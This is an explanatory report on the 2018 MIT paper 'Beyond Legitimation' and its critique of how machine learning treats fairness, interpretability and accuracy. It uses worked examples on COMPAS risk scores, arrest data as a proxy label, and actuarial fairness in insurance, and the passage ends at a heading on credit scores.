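# The 2018 paper "Beyond Legitimation" on fairness, interpretability and accuracy in machine learning

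## What is "Beyond Legitimation", and what debate did it enter?

"Beyond Legitimation" is a 2018 paper about machine learning, in which a computer fits a statistical model to past records to predict new cases. Its five authors argue that researchers had reduced fairness, interpretability and accuracy to computable measures, and had neglected the history behind the data, the assumptions behind the models and the politics of using them. They warn that a system that does well on these measures can make an unjust practice easier to accept without making it more just.

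"Beyond Legitimation" is by Rodrigo Ochigame, Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar, Madars Virza and Joichi Ito, all then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Ochigame was a doctoral candidate in MIT's programme in history, anthropology, and science, technology and society, according to the Jain Family Institute's *Rodrigo Ochigame* page. The other four worked at the MIT Media Lab, which Ito ran at the time. The lab's *Joi Ito* page lists him as a former director and professor of the practice. Ochigame later wrote a critical account of the AI ethics research around Ito.

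The full title is *Beyond Legitimation: Rethinking Fairness, Interpretability, and Accuracy in Machine Learning*. Green (2021), in the reference list of *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, and Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, a survey of critiques of the field, both cite it as a paper from "Machine Learning: The Debates", a workshop at the 35th International Conference on Machine Learning. A workshop list from IJCAI (2018), another large AI conference, includes "Machine Learning: The Great Debates" on 15 July, which is very probably the same event. Green and Hu, in *The Myth in the Methodology*, argued at the same workshop that the field treated fairness as a matter of statistical metrics and historical data as a neutral picture of the world.

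A search found no copy of the paper's full text. Phenomenal World's newsletter *Legitimate Assessment* quotes the introduction at length, and Weinberg summarises the argument, with quotations and page numbers.

### Risk scores before trial

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether to release the accused person until trial or keep them in jail (pretrial detention). In many cases, the outcome has depended on whether the defendant could post cash bail. Risk assessment tools give judges another basis for the decision. They use statistics to estimate how likely a person is to be rearrested or to miss court, typically from facts such as age and criminal history.

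Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, describe the change as a move from a "resource-based" to a "risk-based" approach. They also point out that little of it was new. American criminal justice has used risk assessments of some kind since the 1920s, and nearly all the tools in use when they wrote were regression models, which add up a handful of weighted facts about a person. Defendants usually saw their final score but had no right to see how it was calculated.

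One of these tools was COMPAS, which the company Northpointe sold to courts across the country. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, in which Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) described the software in the subtitle as "biased against blacks". The reporters had compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened to each person over the next two years. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported a mediocre overall record, with the scores predicting reoffending correctly 61% of the time and violent reoffending 20% of the time. The outcry was over how the mistakes were distributed between black and white defendants. Green recounts that, among people with no new arrest in those two years, black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to carry a high-risk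 label.

Northpointe and some academics replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong test. In their view, a fair score means the same thing whoever receives it. If "high risk" means a certain chance of rearrest for a white defendant, it should mean the same chance for a black defendant, and COMPAS met that standard.

### Two ways for a score to be fair

ProPublica relied on the *false positive rate*, the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the tool wrongly flags. Northpointe relied on *predictive parity*, which holds when flagged people have the predicted outcome at the same rate in every group.

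Other defenders of COMPAS preferred *calibration*. If a calibrated tool gives people a 10% risk, about 10% of them have the recorded outcome, in every group. COMPAS reports a rank from 1 to 10 rather than a percentage, so Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used a version of calibration that requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Calibration applies to each score separately, while predictive parity considers everyone above a chosen cut-off together. A calibrated tool can therefore fail predictive parity if one group's flagged members mostly score just above the cut-off and the other's score far above it.

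Researchers had not settled on a vocabulary in these years. Barabas and colleagues use "predictive parity" to mean similar accuracy across groups, a demand they attribute to the critics of COMPAS, whereas Chouldechova uses it for Northpointe's test. This report uses the term in Chouldechova's sense.

Green states the moral idea behind each measure. Equal error rates reflect the idea that people who go on to behave alike should be treated alike. Predictive parity and calibration reflect the idea that people who are equally likely to behave in some way should be treated alike. Both ideas sound reasonable, and a person could easily hold both without noticing any tension between them.

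Chouldechova checked COMPAS against three fairness criteria, using ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants (3,696 black and 2,454 white). COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or higher, but its error rates differed between the two groups at every cut-off. ProPublica and Northpointe were therefore both right about the numbers, and the next question was whether a better tool could have satisfied both.

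### How the dispute became one about formulas

It could not, and the proof takes a few lines. Take a group in which a share *p* of people will have the outcome; this share is the group's base rate. The tool misses some of them, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share it misses. The people it rightly flags therefore make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who do have the outcome. Then every right flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiply the two, divide by the share of the group without the outcome, 1 − *p*, and the result is Chouldechova's identity for the false positive rate:

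FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Predictive parity requires the same PPV in both groups. If the base rates differ, the first factor differs, so the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. Two invented groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, show the size of the effect.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
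| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A harmless member of group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as a harmless member of group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses the same share of the people it is meant to find in each. Suppose the designer lowers group A's false alarm rate to 7.5% and keeps PPV at 0.7. Under the identity, FNR in group A must then rise to 82.5%, which means the tool would miss more than four in five of the people in that group it is meant to find.

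In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and equal miss rates, that difference alone makes the black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who went on to reoffend, which widens the gap. Equal PPV and equal error rates are possible together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and Green calls both conditions exceedingly rare. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues reached a closely related result for calibration and average scores at about the same time.

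Chouldechova then worked out how the imbalance affects penalties. In the simplest policy, a high-risk label brings a long penalty and a low-risk label a short one. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is then the difference between the long and short penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. If a high-risk label meant 60 extra days in jail, members of the invented group A who will not reoffend would serve on average 13.5 days more than their counterparts in group B.

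This was an advance on accusation and rebuttal. It showed that a court would have to choose which kind of unfairness to tolerate, however well the tool was engineered. But it also gave computer scientists the kind of problem they were good at, and the literature grew in that direction. Weinberg describes how the COMPAS dispute led to competing statistical definitions of fairness, which then informed software toolkits from IBM and Google. None of the definitions could express the question of whether a court ought to jail people on the strength of a forecast. Chouldechova had seen the danger, and wrote in the introduction to her paper that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The criticism in "Beyond Legitimation" is thus of a habit in the field, and some of the people who did the mathematics had said much the same.

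Accuracy had a standard measure too. Lowering the cut-off on a risk score flags a larger share of the people who will be rearrested, but also a larger share of those who will not. The *ROC curve* plots the first share against the second at every cut-off. The area under the curve, or *AUC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who is rearrested scores higher than a randomly chosen person who is not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means perfect ranking.

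*Interpretability*, in the 2018 debate, meant how well people can follow the way a model reaches its output. Some researchers built models simple enough to read, such as a short list of factors with points attached. Others left the model as a "black box" and wrote a second program to explain it. Many believed that making a model easier to interpret made it less accurate. Barabas and colleagues cite work by Grant Duwe and KiDeuk Kim in which machine learning models predicted reoffending better than classical regression but were hard to interpret. A few months after the workshop, Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) called the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for well-structured data. Both sides were concerned with explaining how a model gets from a person's data to that person's score.

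### The earlier paper: "Interventions over Predictions"

Four of the five authors, Barabas, Dinakar, Ito and Virza, had already tried to redirect the debate in "Interventions over Predictions", which they wrote with Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard. They posted it in December 2017 and published it at the February 2018 Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in New York. They argue that the main ethical issue with risk assessment is "not simply one of bias or accuracy" but of purpose. Weighing one fairness measure against another assumes that the tool's purpose is to forecast what a person will do.

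Barabas and colleagues have two complaints about forecasting. The first is about its consequences. A judge can use a prediction of high risk to decide against releasing someone, but can't learn from it what would lower the risk. Detention also does harm. They cite research in which high bail, which often leads to detention, raised reoffending in the long run. They also cite a study by Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang in which detention weakened defendants' position in plea bargaining, and the resulting convictions reduced their later employment. Someone detained as a risk may therefore be a greater risk on release, with a longer record that counts toward their next risk score.

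The second complaint is that regression and machine learning find covariates, meaning measured facts about a person or setting, that correlate with rearrest, but do not establish which of them cause it. This matters for treatment because, from the 1980s onwards, designers added "needs" such as employment and substance abuse to their tools so that staff could use the same instrument to choose a treatment. Barabas and colleagues borrow an example from Seth Prins and Adam Reich. Intensive policing of a neighbourhood produces more rearrests and also resentment of the police, which an assessment may record as "antisocial cognition". Resentment will then predict rearrest well, and a probation officer who reads the score as a diagnosis will order therapy for it. Even if the therapy changes the person's attitude, the rearrests will continue because the patrols that cause them have not changed.

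Prins and Reich also point out that a condition shared by nearly everyone in the criminal justice system cannot help distinguish one defendant from another, so a regression will give it little weight however much crime it causes. If almost all defendants grew up poor, for example, poverty will look unimportant in the model.

"Beyond Legitimation" proposes keeping machine learning, but using it to search large datasets for covariates that might matter. These would then go into a causal model, which estimates how an outcome changes when somebody changes one of its supposed causes. The best test is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the intervention. Where a trial is impossible or unethical, researchers can compare similar people who happened to receive different treatment.

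In a hypothetical case, a tool estimates that a defendant has a 30% risk of missing court, and the judge, who considers that too high, orders detention. Under the other approach, an analysis of past cases first finds that long journeys to the courthouse correlate strongly with missed hearings. The court then tests free transport and text-message reminders, and finds that they halve missed appearances among people who live far away. The judge now has a reason to release the same defendant with a bus pass and a reminder, because the 30% estimate assumed that the defendant would get no help.

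Later research supports the distinction. *predictive vs causal targeting of social interventions* describes a study that re-examined policy areas with randomised trials to test whether the people at highest predicted risk also gained most from help. Risk predictions were "at best a noisy proxy". *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a post about a working paper, sets out a similar view that installing a predictive system is a change of policy and should be compared with how the office made its decisions before.

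The proposal is still demanding. Barabas and colleagues report that only 16% of the criminal justice interventions in one large survey of evaluations had been tested in a randomised experiment, and they acknowledge the ethical objections to experimenting on people in custody. Courts must also decide what to do with a causal finding. The paper cites a Florida study in which electronic monitoring of released defendants reduced new criminal activity, with the smallest reduction among violent offenders, but this result does not settle whether a judge should put a tracking device on someone who has not been convicted. A few months later, the group turned to questions of this kind, with Ochigame as first author.

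## What does the paper say is missing from accuracy, interpretability and fairness?

Ochigame and colleagues trace the narrow meanings of all three words to researchers' habit of treating ethical and political issues, and questions about what anyone can know, as "strictly computational problems", a phrase from the introduction quoted by Phenomenal World. In their view, the field was very careful about computation but often "lack[ed] rigor" about where data come from, what a model assumes and what happens when an institution uses it. Rigour matters for scientific as well as moral reasons, so even a reader who has no objection to American courts could accept much of this criticism.

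### Accuracy and where the records come from

Ochigame and colleagues write that accuracy had become "a simple matter of ROC curves". A ROC curve compares a model's ranking of people with the outcomes in a dataset, and statisticians already disagreed about how to summarise that comparison. According to RStudio's *ROC Curves* (2019), Andrew Bradley recommended the area under the curve (AUC) over overall accuracy as a single-number measure in 1997. David Hand later called the AUC "fundamentally incoherent" because of how it weighs one kind of mistake against the other. A better summary would not address the concern of Ochigame and colleagues, who want researchers to examine "the historical processes that generate data".

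For a risk assessment tool, the recorded outcome is often a rearrest. This is a proxy label, meaning it stands in for the outcome of interest, which is reoffending. An arrest usually follows an offence, or the suspicion of one, but it also requires a police officer to be nearby and decide to act.

In an invented example that is not from the paper, groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, and 200 people in each group commit an offence during the year. Police patrol A's streets more heavily, so they arrest half the offenders in A and a quarter of those in B. They arrest nobody else.

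| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 200 | 200 |
| Arrested | 100 | 50 |
| Not arrested | 900 | 950 |
| Model's score | 10% | 5% |

The model's only input is a person's group. It is calibrated on arrests, since police do arrest 10% of group A and 5% of group B. Its AUC is calculated by pairing each of the 150 arrested people with each of the 1,850 others, which makes 277,500 pairs. A pair counts as one if the arrested person has the higher score and as a half if the scores tie.

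- Arrested person from A, other person from B: 100 × 950 = 95,000 pairs, which count in full.
- Both from the same group: 100 × 900 + 50 × 950 = 137,500 ties, which count as 68,750.
- Arrested person from B, other person from A: 50 × 900 = 45,000 pairs, which count for nothing.

AUC against arrests = (95,000 + 68,750) / 277,500 ≈ 0.59

Pairing each of the 400 offenders with each of the 1,600 people who did not offend gives 640,000 pairs. In 160,000 of them, the offender is in A and the other person is in B. Another 160,000 are the other way round, and the remaining 320,000 are ties.

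AUC against offending = (160,000 + 160,000) / 640,000 = 0.50

The model is no better than chance at finding offenders. Its advantage over chance in predicting arrests comes entirely from the patrols, and more records from the same streets would only make the estimate of the arrest rates more precise.

The distortion affects excellent tools as well as those a court might reject, such as one with an AUC of 0.59. Suppose some other fact about people identifies every offender. A model that uses only this fact has an AUC of about 0.93 when measured against arrests, rather than 1, because the 250 offenders whom the police never caught have the same score as the 150 they did catch. If the designer adds group membership, so that offenders score 50% in A and 25% in B, the AUC rises to about 0.95. A developer who picks the model with the higher AUC will therefore pick the one that gives an offender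 in A twice the score of an offender in B.

The choice of label also affects whether accuracy and fairness appear to conflict. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) describes a prevailing view that the formal trade-off between accuracy and fairness corresponds directly to a conflict between social values. In the original example, a designer who wanted to treat the groups equally could give everybody the average score of 7.5%. Measured against arrests, the AUC would fall from 0.59 to 0.50, and an evaluation might report the difference as accuracy lost by making the scores fairer. Measured against offending, the AUC is 0.50 both before and after the change.

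The example assumes its conclusion, because it makes the offending rates equal and lets only the policing differ. Real arrest records contain some information about offending, and how much varies with the offence and the place. Records of missed hearings are different because the court sees who turned up, though it may not know why someone stayed away. The criticism is therefore a reason to examine each label separately rather than reject them all in advance. Arrest records alone cannot show whether the difference lies in offending or in policing. If B had only 100 offenders and police caught half of them, as in A, the arrest figures would be the same. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher would need evidence from outside the dataset, such as surveys of victims or logs of patrols.

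Some defenders of prediction accept this much. Sharad Goel, in a talk abstract printed in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, argued that it is often best to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. But he also warned that one must "carefully define and measure the targets of prediction", and that popular fairness formulas generally don't repair a badly chosen target.

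Ochigame and Ito, who co-wrote the paper, later took the point about arrests further. According to the course notes in Ito's *Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Ochigame's "The Illusion of Algorithmic Fairness", then forthcoming, argued that predictive policing algorithms predict future policing rather than future crime. Ito applied this to pretrial tools, arguing that if rearrests mostly reflect what police do, predicting them more accurately may not be worthwhile, and the debate should move to the system of incarceration itself.

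### Interpretability and what a readable formula leaves out

"Beyond Legitimation" argues that interpretability had come to mean the "mere exposition" of an algorithm, a list of its steps or of the factors it combines. The paper also calls for "rigorous explanations of the background assumptions of models."

The model in the arrest example is ideal by the narrower standard. Its formula is 10% for A and 5% for B, and anyone can apply it. But a judge who read the formula would probably conclude that people in A are twice as likely to offend as people in B, which is false.

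A more realistic formula, also invented, might give a defendant two points for being under 25, one for each past conviction and two for a missed hearing. A score of four or more means "high risk", for which the guidance to judges recommends detention. A defendant can check the sum by hand, but it doesn't show which outcome the score is meant to predict. The designer may have counted any rearrest within two years, treating shoplifting and assault the same. A formula fitted only to violent rearrests might rank people quite differently.

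The cut-off also contains a judgement. Suppose that four points correspond to a 25% chance of rearrest. Among defendants with exactly that score, the court will detain three people who would not have been rearrested for each one who would. Even if detention prevents every rearrest, this makes sense only if one rearrest is at least three times as bad as one needless detention. In general, for a cut-off at probability *t*, a rearrest must be at least (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad. Readers can't tell from the points whether somebody weighed those harms or picked four points because it produced a manageable number of detainees. The formula also doesn't include the decision to detain, since the county could use the same points to decide who gets a text-message reminder.

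The choice of factors also has a history. According to Barabas and colleagues, American risk assessment tools of the 1920s rested on loosely structured clinical judgement and were meant to help professionals choose a treatment. They went out of favour in the 1970s, when critics called them subjective and inaccurate and many people in corrections had come to believe that "nothing works". Their replacements relied on fixed facts such as age and criminal history, and on regression, which lets a researcher select a factor "without necessarily having to understand why that factor is significant". Barabas and colleagues connect these tools with a shift in penal policy from rehabilitation to incapacitation, or preventing crime by locking people up. A rule such as "one point per conviction" is perfectly legible, but a reader who doesn't know this history could easily miss the assumption that a person's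 risk is something to contain rather than change.

Six years later, two Google researchers, Smart and Kasirzadeh, developed a similar idea in *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024). They observe that the standard techniques all explain an output in terms of the model, whether researchers keep the model simple or analyse a complex one after training. A counterfactual explanation might tell a rejected applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that some outputs also need a "socio-structural" explanation, which refers to the institutions, norms and distribution of resources around the model.

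The paper explains the term with an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to award one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. The explanation of her grade has to include the grading rule and her classmates' work, as well as the quality of her own. Mary's paper was original and thoughtful, but other students may have written papers like that too, and only the best could earn an A.

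Smart and Kasirzadeh's main case is a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that American hospitals used to allocate extra care. The algorithm predicted a patient's healthcare costs, which its designers used as a proxy for need. Care for black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients therefore got lower scores than equally sick white patients, and had to be considerably sicker to qualify for help. A model-centred explanation would probably only identify cost as the important factor. Smart and Kasirzadeh also explain why the costs were lower, pointing to exclusion, poor access to care and underinvestment in black communities.

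This is good evidence for the paper's claim about interpretability, because publishing every weight in the algorithm would have left the harm in place. Part of the remedy was still technical, since Obermeyer and colleagues found that the bias arose from using cost as the label and recommended labels that better reflect people's health. But recognising the label as a mistake required knowing how spending relates to illness in American medicine. The $1,800 gap doesn't show how much each social cause contributed, so a structural explanation needs its own evidence. Smart and Kasirzadeh concede that such explanations require sociological expertise, which many practitioners feel they lack, and aren't always useful.

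Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* argues that counterfactuals and transparency both promise to empower individuals but create new relationships of dependence. It proposes explanations that help the public scrutinise algorithmic government. For example, learning that one fewer missed hearing would have kept them out of jail tells a defendant how the rule applied to them, but voters who want to challenge the rule need to know why the county jails people for missing hearings.

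### Fairness and the decision to deploy

Ochigame and colleagues also object to reducing fairness to "a mathematical property of classification algorithms". They argue that before researchers claim a model is fair, they must examine what using it would mean, ethically and politically, "in a specific social context". In their view, no one can call an algorithm fair without considering its use.

Suppose that two counties buy the same risk assessment tool and test it on the same past cases. The tool has the same error rates in both tests, so it gets the same results on every statistical fairness measure. One county then jails the people it flags, while the other sends them text reminders and a bus pass. Someone wrongly flagged spends weeks in jail in the first county and gets an unnecessary text message in the second. It would be odd to call the two schemes equally fair, but the scores and past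 outcomes are the same for both.

Green and Hu, whose paper is the closest companion to this one, give a fuller account of what the formulas leave out. They divide the technical definitions into two families. *Procedural* definitions start from a maxim, and the best-known example, from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, is that similar people should be treated similarly. Engineers turn this into a mathematical measure of how similar two people are. Green and Hu object that people can all endorse the maxim and still disagree about which features make two people similar, and most disputes about fairness are about this question. For example, two defendants with identical records may not be similar if one lives on a heavily patrolled street.

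*Statistical* definitions compare results across groups, for example by requiring equal error rates. Green and Hu object that people are owed some things regardless of how others fare. COMPAS made many mistakes about both black and white defendants, which would be concerning even if the error rates had been equal. Comparing groups also can't show whether the tool serves a just purpose. Green and Hu think both families of definitions capture something necessary, impartial procedure in one case and protection from unequal harm in the other, but that even together they leave out the social and moral setting.

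Green and Hu also describe how a tool can change the practice it is used in. Sentencing has several aims, including incapacitation, deterrence, rehabilitation and just punishment, but only incapacitation has a measure that suits machine learning, which is reoffending. A judge who sees a reoffending score in every case may start to give incapacitation more weight, and sentencing policy could then shift without a vote or a public debate. They present this as a danger and offer no measurements of it, but no fairness test of the score itself would detect such a shift.

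The two papers agree that researchers had mistaken a metric for the social ideal, and both want the field to change its methods. They differ in scope, since Green and Hu write mainly about fairness, and in what they emphasise about data. Green and Hu criticise researchers for treating historical records as neutral, but their central argument about COMPAS holds even if the records are correct. They accept that black defendants reoffend at higher rates and attribute this to a long history of discrimination, including segregation, police brutality and underfunded social resources. Using even an accurate, calibrated forecast therefore punishes people for having lived under those conditions.

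Changing the arrest example separates the two problems. Suppose A has 200 offenders, B has 100, and police arrest all of them. Scores of 20% and 10% are now calibrated on offending as well as on arrests, so an inquiry into the label would find nothing wrong with it. But if A's higher rate results from decades of exclusion, Green and Hu's objection still applies in full. That objection depends on a moral premise about who should bear the burden of past injustice, which better data can't supply. Fixing the labels would therefore meet the demand about accuracy but not the separate demand about fairness.

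Green and Hu are more specific about remedies. They want democratic deliberation over the design and adoption of high-stakes tools, broader data collection, and more work that uses machine learning to study institutions, such as studies of police behaviour. The introduction to "Beyond Legitimation" does not specify who should carry out its critical evaluation. Green and Hu also worry that the impossibility results will persuade people that fairness is arbitrary, although the results rule out only a balance of three particular statistics. Ochigame and colleagues instead worry that research on fair and interpretable models will mainly supply "easy answers to concerns of regulatory compliance and public controversy".

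### Does the paper call for reform or refusal?

The introduction begins with the need "to change the core methods and practices of machine learning", which suggests reform, and it does not call for banning or withdrawing any system. The harsher phrase "legitimation system for unjust practices" comes from the newsletter's summary, so it is weak evidence of what the five authors wanted done.

Still, their demand about fairness allows for deciding not to use a model. An evaluation is worthless if the answer can only be yes. If a court concluded that it should never jail people because of a forecast, it would have to reject even a better forecasting tool. This conclusion follows from the standard in the introduction, but isn't stated there.

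"Interventions over Predictions", an earlier paper that shares four authors with "Beyond Legitimation", rejected machine learning as a way to predict individual crime but kept it as a way to look for causes. The introduction to "Beyond Legitimation" does not repeat that proposal. The earlier paper also proposed keeping risk assessment as a diagnostic tool at every stage of the criminal justice process.

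In a *Wired* article quoted by MIT News, Ito warned that "merely relying on historical data and current definitions of fairness" would "lock in the accumulated unfairnesses of the past". The word "merely" suggests a reformer's view, that better data practices and definitions might help. In *Beyond Bias*, Barabas (2020) is more suspicious of such efforts, describing "a new regulatory science" that is emerging to make AI "fair" in criminal law, with "fair" in quotation marks. But Barabas wrote that essay alone two years later, so it can't show what five people agreed on in 2018. The 2018 paper's introduction supports a narrower reading, in which researchers must change how they work and some systems may fail the evaluation. It does not settle whether a court should repair such a system or stop using it.

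## How can a technical standard make a disputed practice acceptable?

A court's power to jail someone before trial has *legitimacy* if the court is morally or politically entitled to it. *Legitimation* is the process by which people come to accept a practice as justified, whether or not it is. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, similarly distinguish "normative" legitimacy, which depends on whether power meets the right moral conditions, from "descriptive" legitimacy, which depends only on what the public believes. They use "legitimation" more favourably, for procedures such as a democratic vote that may confer a real right to power. Ochigame and colleagues were worried about something closer to what Stone and Mittelstadt call a "veneer of legitimacy".

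Public belief is often a fair guide to entitlement, but the public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct became known. Stone and Mittelstadt think automated decisions make such mistakes more likely because people stop questioning institutions they deal with every day, statistical scores look objective, and companies often keep secret how their systems work.

The philosopher Seth Lazar asks of any power who may hold it, how they must use it, and for what ends. Accuracy and fairness concern how someone uses power. A person with an excellent investment record might manage a spendthrift friend's money better than the friend does, but that gives them no right to take over. Similarly, a good error rate does not explain why Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, should have any influence over who goes to jail.

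Some philosophers hold that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative. On their view, a tool's test results could count directly towards its legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt reject this, but they accept that good ends can sometimes justify a particular use of illegitimate power, such as enforcing murder laws in apartheid South Africa. A court might therefore have good reason to use a well-tested tool but still owe defendants a justification of its right to use it.

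### From an objection to a measurement

The disputes that Ochigame described in later essays mostly follow the same course. Someone challenges a practice, and its defenders restate the challenge as a measurable defect, which they then repair. The practice continues, often in better standing than before, although nobody has answered the original objection.

In the earlier invented example, a tool wrongly flagged 150 of the 500 harmless people in group A and 60 of the 800 in group B. Suppose a county jails everyone the tool flags, and residents object to jailing people for what they might do. The county treats this as a complaint about unequal error rates and hires an engineer, who sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the tool wrongly flags 20% of the harmless people in each. The county now wrongly jails 100 people from A and 160 from B, or 260 in total instead of 210. A shared rate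 below about 16% would have reduced the total. Any shared rate would make the error rates equal, but none would address the residents' objection to jailing people for what they might do.

Restating an objection as a technical standard is not necessarily dishonest, and sometimes the standard captures the whole objection. ProPublica complained specifically about COMPAS's error rates, so equal error rates would have met that complaint. Restating an objection this way is open to criticism when the challengers were asking whether anyone should engage in the practice at all.

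It is harder to show that the practice survived because of the technical standard. A practice can also survive because it is cheap, its owners have good lobbyists, or voters like it. The standard made a difference only if somebody would otherwise have restricted the practice.

### The long history of fair formulas

*The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) traces the hope of settling disputes by calculation back to the seventeenth century. In their letters of 1654, often treated as the start of probability theory, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat discussed how to divide the stakes fairly when a game of chance is interrupted. Gottfried Leibniz imagined a formal language in which two people who disagreed could sit down at an abacus and say "let us calculate". In 1706, during negotiations over the union of England and Scotland, a compound-interest calculation helped set the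 sum of £398,085 and 10 shillings that the English government would pay Scottish stakeholders in return for higher future taxes.

The calculation gave the negotiators the price they needed, but a Scot could not have used it to decide whether to want the union. Ochigame argues that people who prescribe a definition of fairness tend to state only some of the issues, "while pretending that what is plainly stated is exhaustive". The essay's main modern example is insurance.

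### Insurance and "actuarial fairness"

Ito's 2019 *Wired* essay, *Supposedly ‘fair’ algorithms can perpetuate discrimination*, begins with the older idea of *risk spreading*, in which a church or village pools its resources to help anyone who suffers a misfortune. *Risk classification* instead sorts people by their expected cost and charges them accordingly. It became more common after the Second World War, partly because a company that classified its customers more finely could attract low-cost customers and leave high-cost ones to its competitors.

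Insurers also drew red lines on maps around districts they considered too risky to insure, a practice called redlining. Lenders required insurance, so people in those districts could not get loans to buy or repair property. After the riots of 1967, a federal panel found that redlining had helped create the poor conditions that insurers gave as their reason for refusing coverage. New laws banned redlining, but according to Ito it continued, and insurers defended their decisions with increasingly elaborate statistics.

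In the 1970s, civil rights and feminist activists argued that risk classification in insurance pricing was itself discriminatory. Women's groups wanted "unisex" insurance, with the same prices and benefits for both sexes. The industry answered with *actuarial fairness*, the principle that each person should pay for their own risk.

Suppose a car insurer expects annual claims of $600 from the average man and $400 from the average woman. Under actuarial fairness, those are the fair prices, and charging everyone $500 would be unfair because every woman would pay $100 towards the men's claims. An activist can challenge these prices by showing that the $600 or the $400 is wrong. But an activist who thinks sex should not affect the price has no figure to dispute. It is also misleading to say that people pay for "their own risk", since a careful man pays $600 because of how other men drive.

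The industry took this argument to the public. In her column *The Foolishness of Unisex Insurance*, Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative who campaigned against the proposal, approvingly describes an advertisement that showed a father and son on a fishing trip and explained why the son paid less for life insurance. According to Ochigame, the industry also presented fairness as a technical matter that activists were not equipped to judge.

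Two bills before Congress in 1983, H.R. 100 and S. 372, would have outlawed the use of sex in setting insurance rates and benefits. The Heritage Foundation's *The High Cost of Unisex Insurance* attributes them to Congressman John Dingell and Senator Robert Packwood. Federal unisex legislation failed, and Ochigame credits the industry's promotion of actuarial fairness with defeating it. Ito partly blames the activists' tactics, saying they lost "because they insisted on arguing about the accuracy of certain statistics" when they should have asked whether actuarial fairness was a valid basis for insurance.

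Both accounts rely on the research of Caley Horan, a historian at MIT, so they are not independent. Ito says Ochigame recommended her work. MIT News, describing Horan's book *Insurance Era*, likewise reports that the insurance industry had won by the early 1980s by claiming that actuarial fairness justified different rates.

Opponents of the bills gave the simpler explanation that women would have paid more for car insurance. In Phyllis Schlafly's *Unisex Insurance Suffers Fatal Blow*, members of a House committee choose an amendment that allows lower car insurance rates for women over full equality, because no politician wants to explain to women voters why their premiums have gone up by hundreds of dollars. Schlafly was not a neutral observer, but her explanation is plausible, and a member of Congress could have voted that way without any theory of fairness.

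Still, the two explanations overlap. A move from $400 to $500 looks like a loss inflicted on women if $400 was the proper price, as it was under actuarial fairness. If the $500 system had come first, moving to the $400 one would look like a surcharge on men.

The industry's argument did not win in every state. Phyllis Schlafly's *Chickens Come Home to Roost on Unisex Insurance* reports that three state legislatures passed unisex laws and that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court required equal rates there. California later joined the few states that ban the use of gender in car insurance pricing, according to *Gendered Market Devices* (2024). But the LPE Project's *The Puzzling Persistence of Gender Discrimination in Insurance* points out that gender classifications have largely disappeared from employment, housing and credit. Insurers already had an argument that treating the sexes differently was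 fair, which could help explain why insurance is an exception, but their business also differed from those others in many ways.

Ochigame also describes an earlier dispute that insurers lost. In 1881, life insurance companies began to charge black customers more than white ones, citing differences in average mortality. Three years later Julius Chappelle, a black state representative in Massachusetts, proposed a bill to forbid this. The bill's opponents cited death statistics, while Chappelle and his allies talked about what black Americans could achieve in the future. The bill passed, and five other states later passed similar ones. This fits Ito's tactical advice, since Chappelle's side won by shifting the debate away from the figures. But the two campaigns were ninety years apart and concerned different groups, so the comparison mainly shows that a statistical defence can fail.

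Horan's earlier dissertation, *Actuarial Age* (2011), describes a slower change, in which resistance faded in the last decades of the century as Americans came to see insurance classifications as "natural and inevitable". This is legitimation in the full sense, but it took decades and cannot by itself explain a committee vote. Actuarial fairness probably helped the industry by giving legislators a respectable reason to leave pricing alone, but the evidence does not show that the bills would have passed without it.

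The comparison with machine learning has limits, as Ochigame recognises. In the 1970s, the industry equated fairness with accurate prediction. Today's researchers usually treat fairness as a separate goal that may conflict with accuracy or profit, so an institution can have to give up some of either to meet their standard. Ochigame objects that the new definitions, like the old one, do not cover whether to classify people at all.

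### Credit scores and the law

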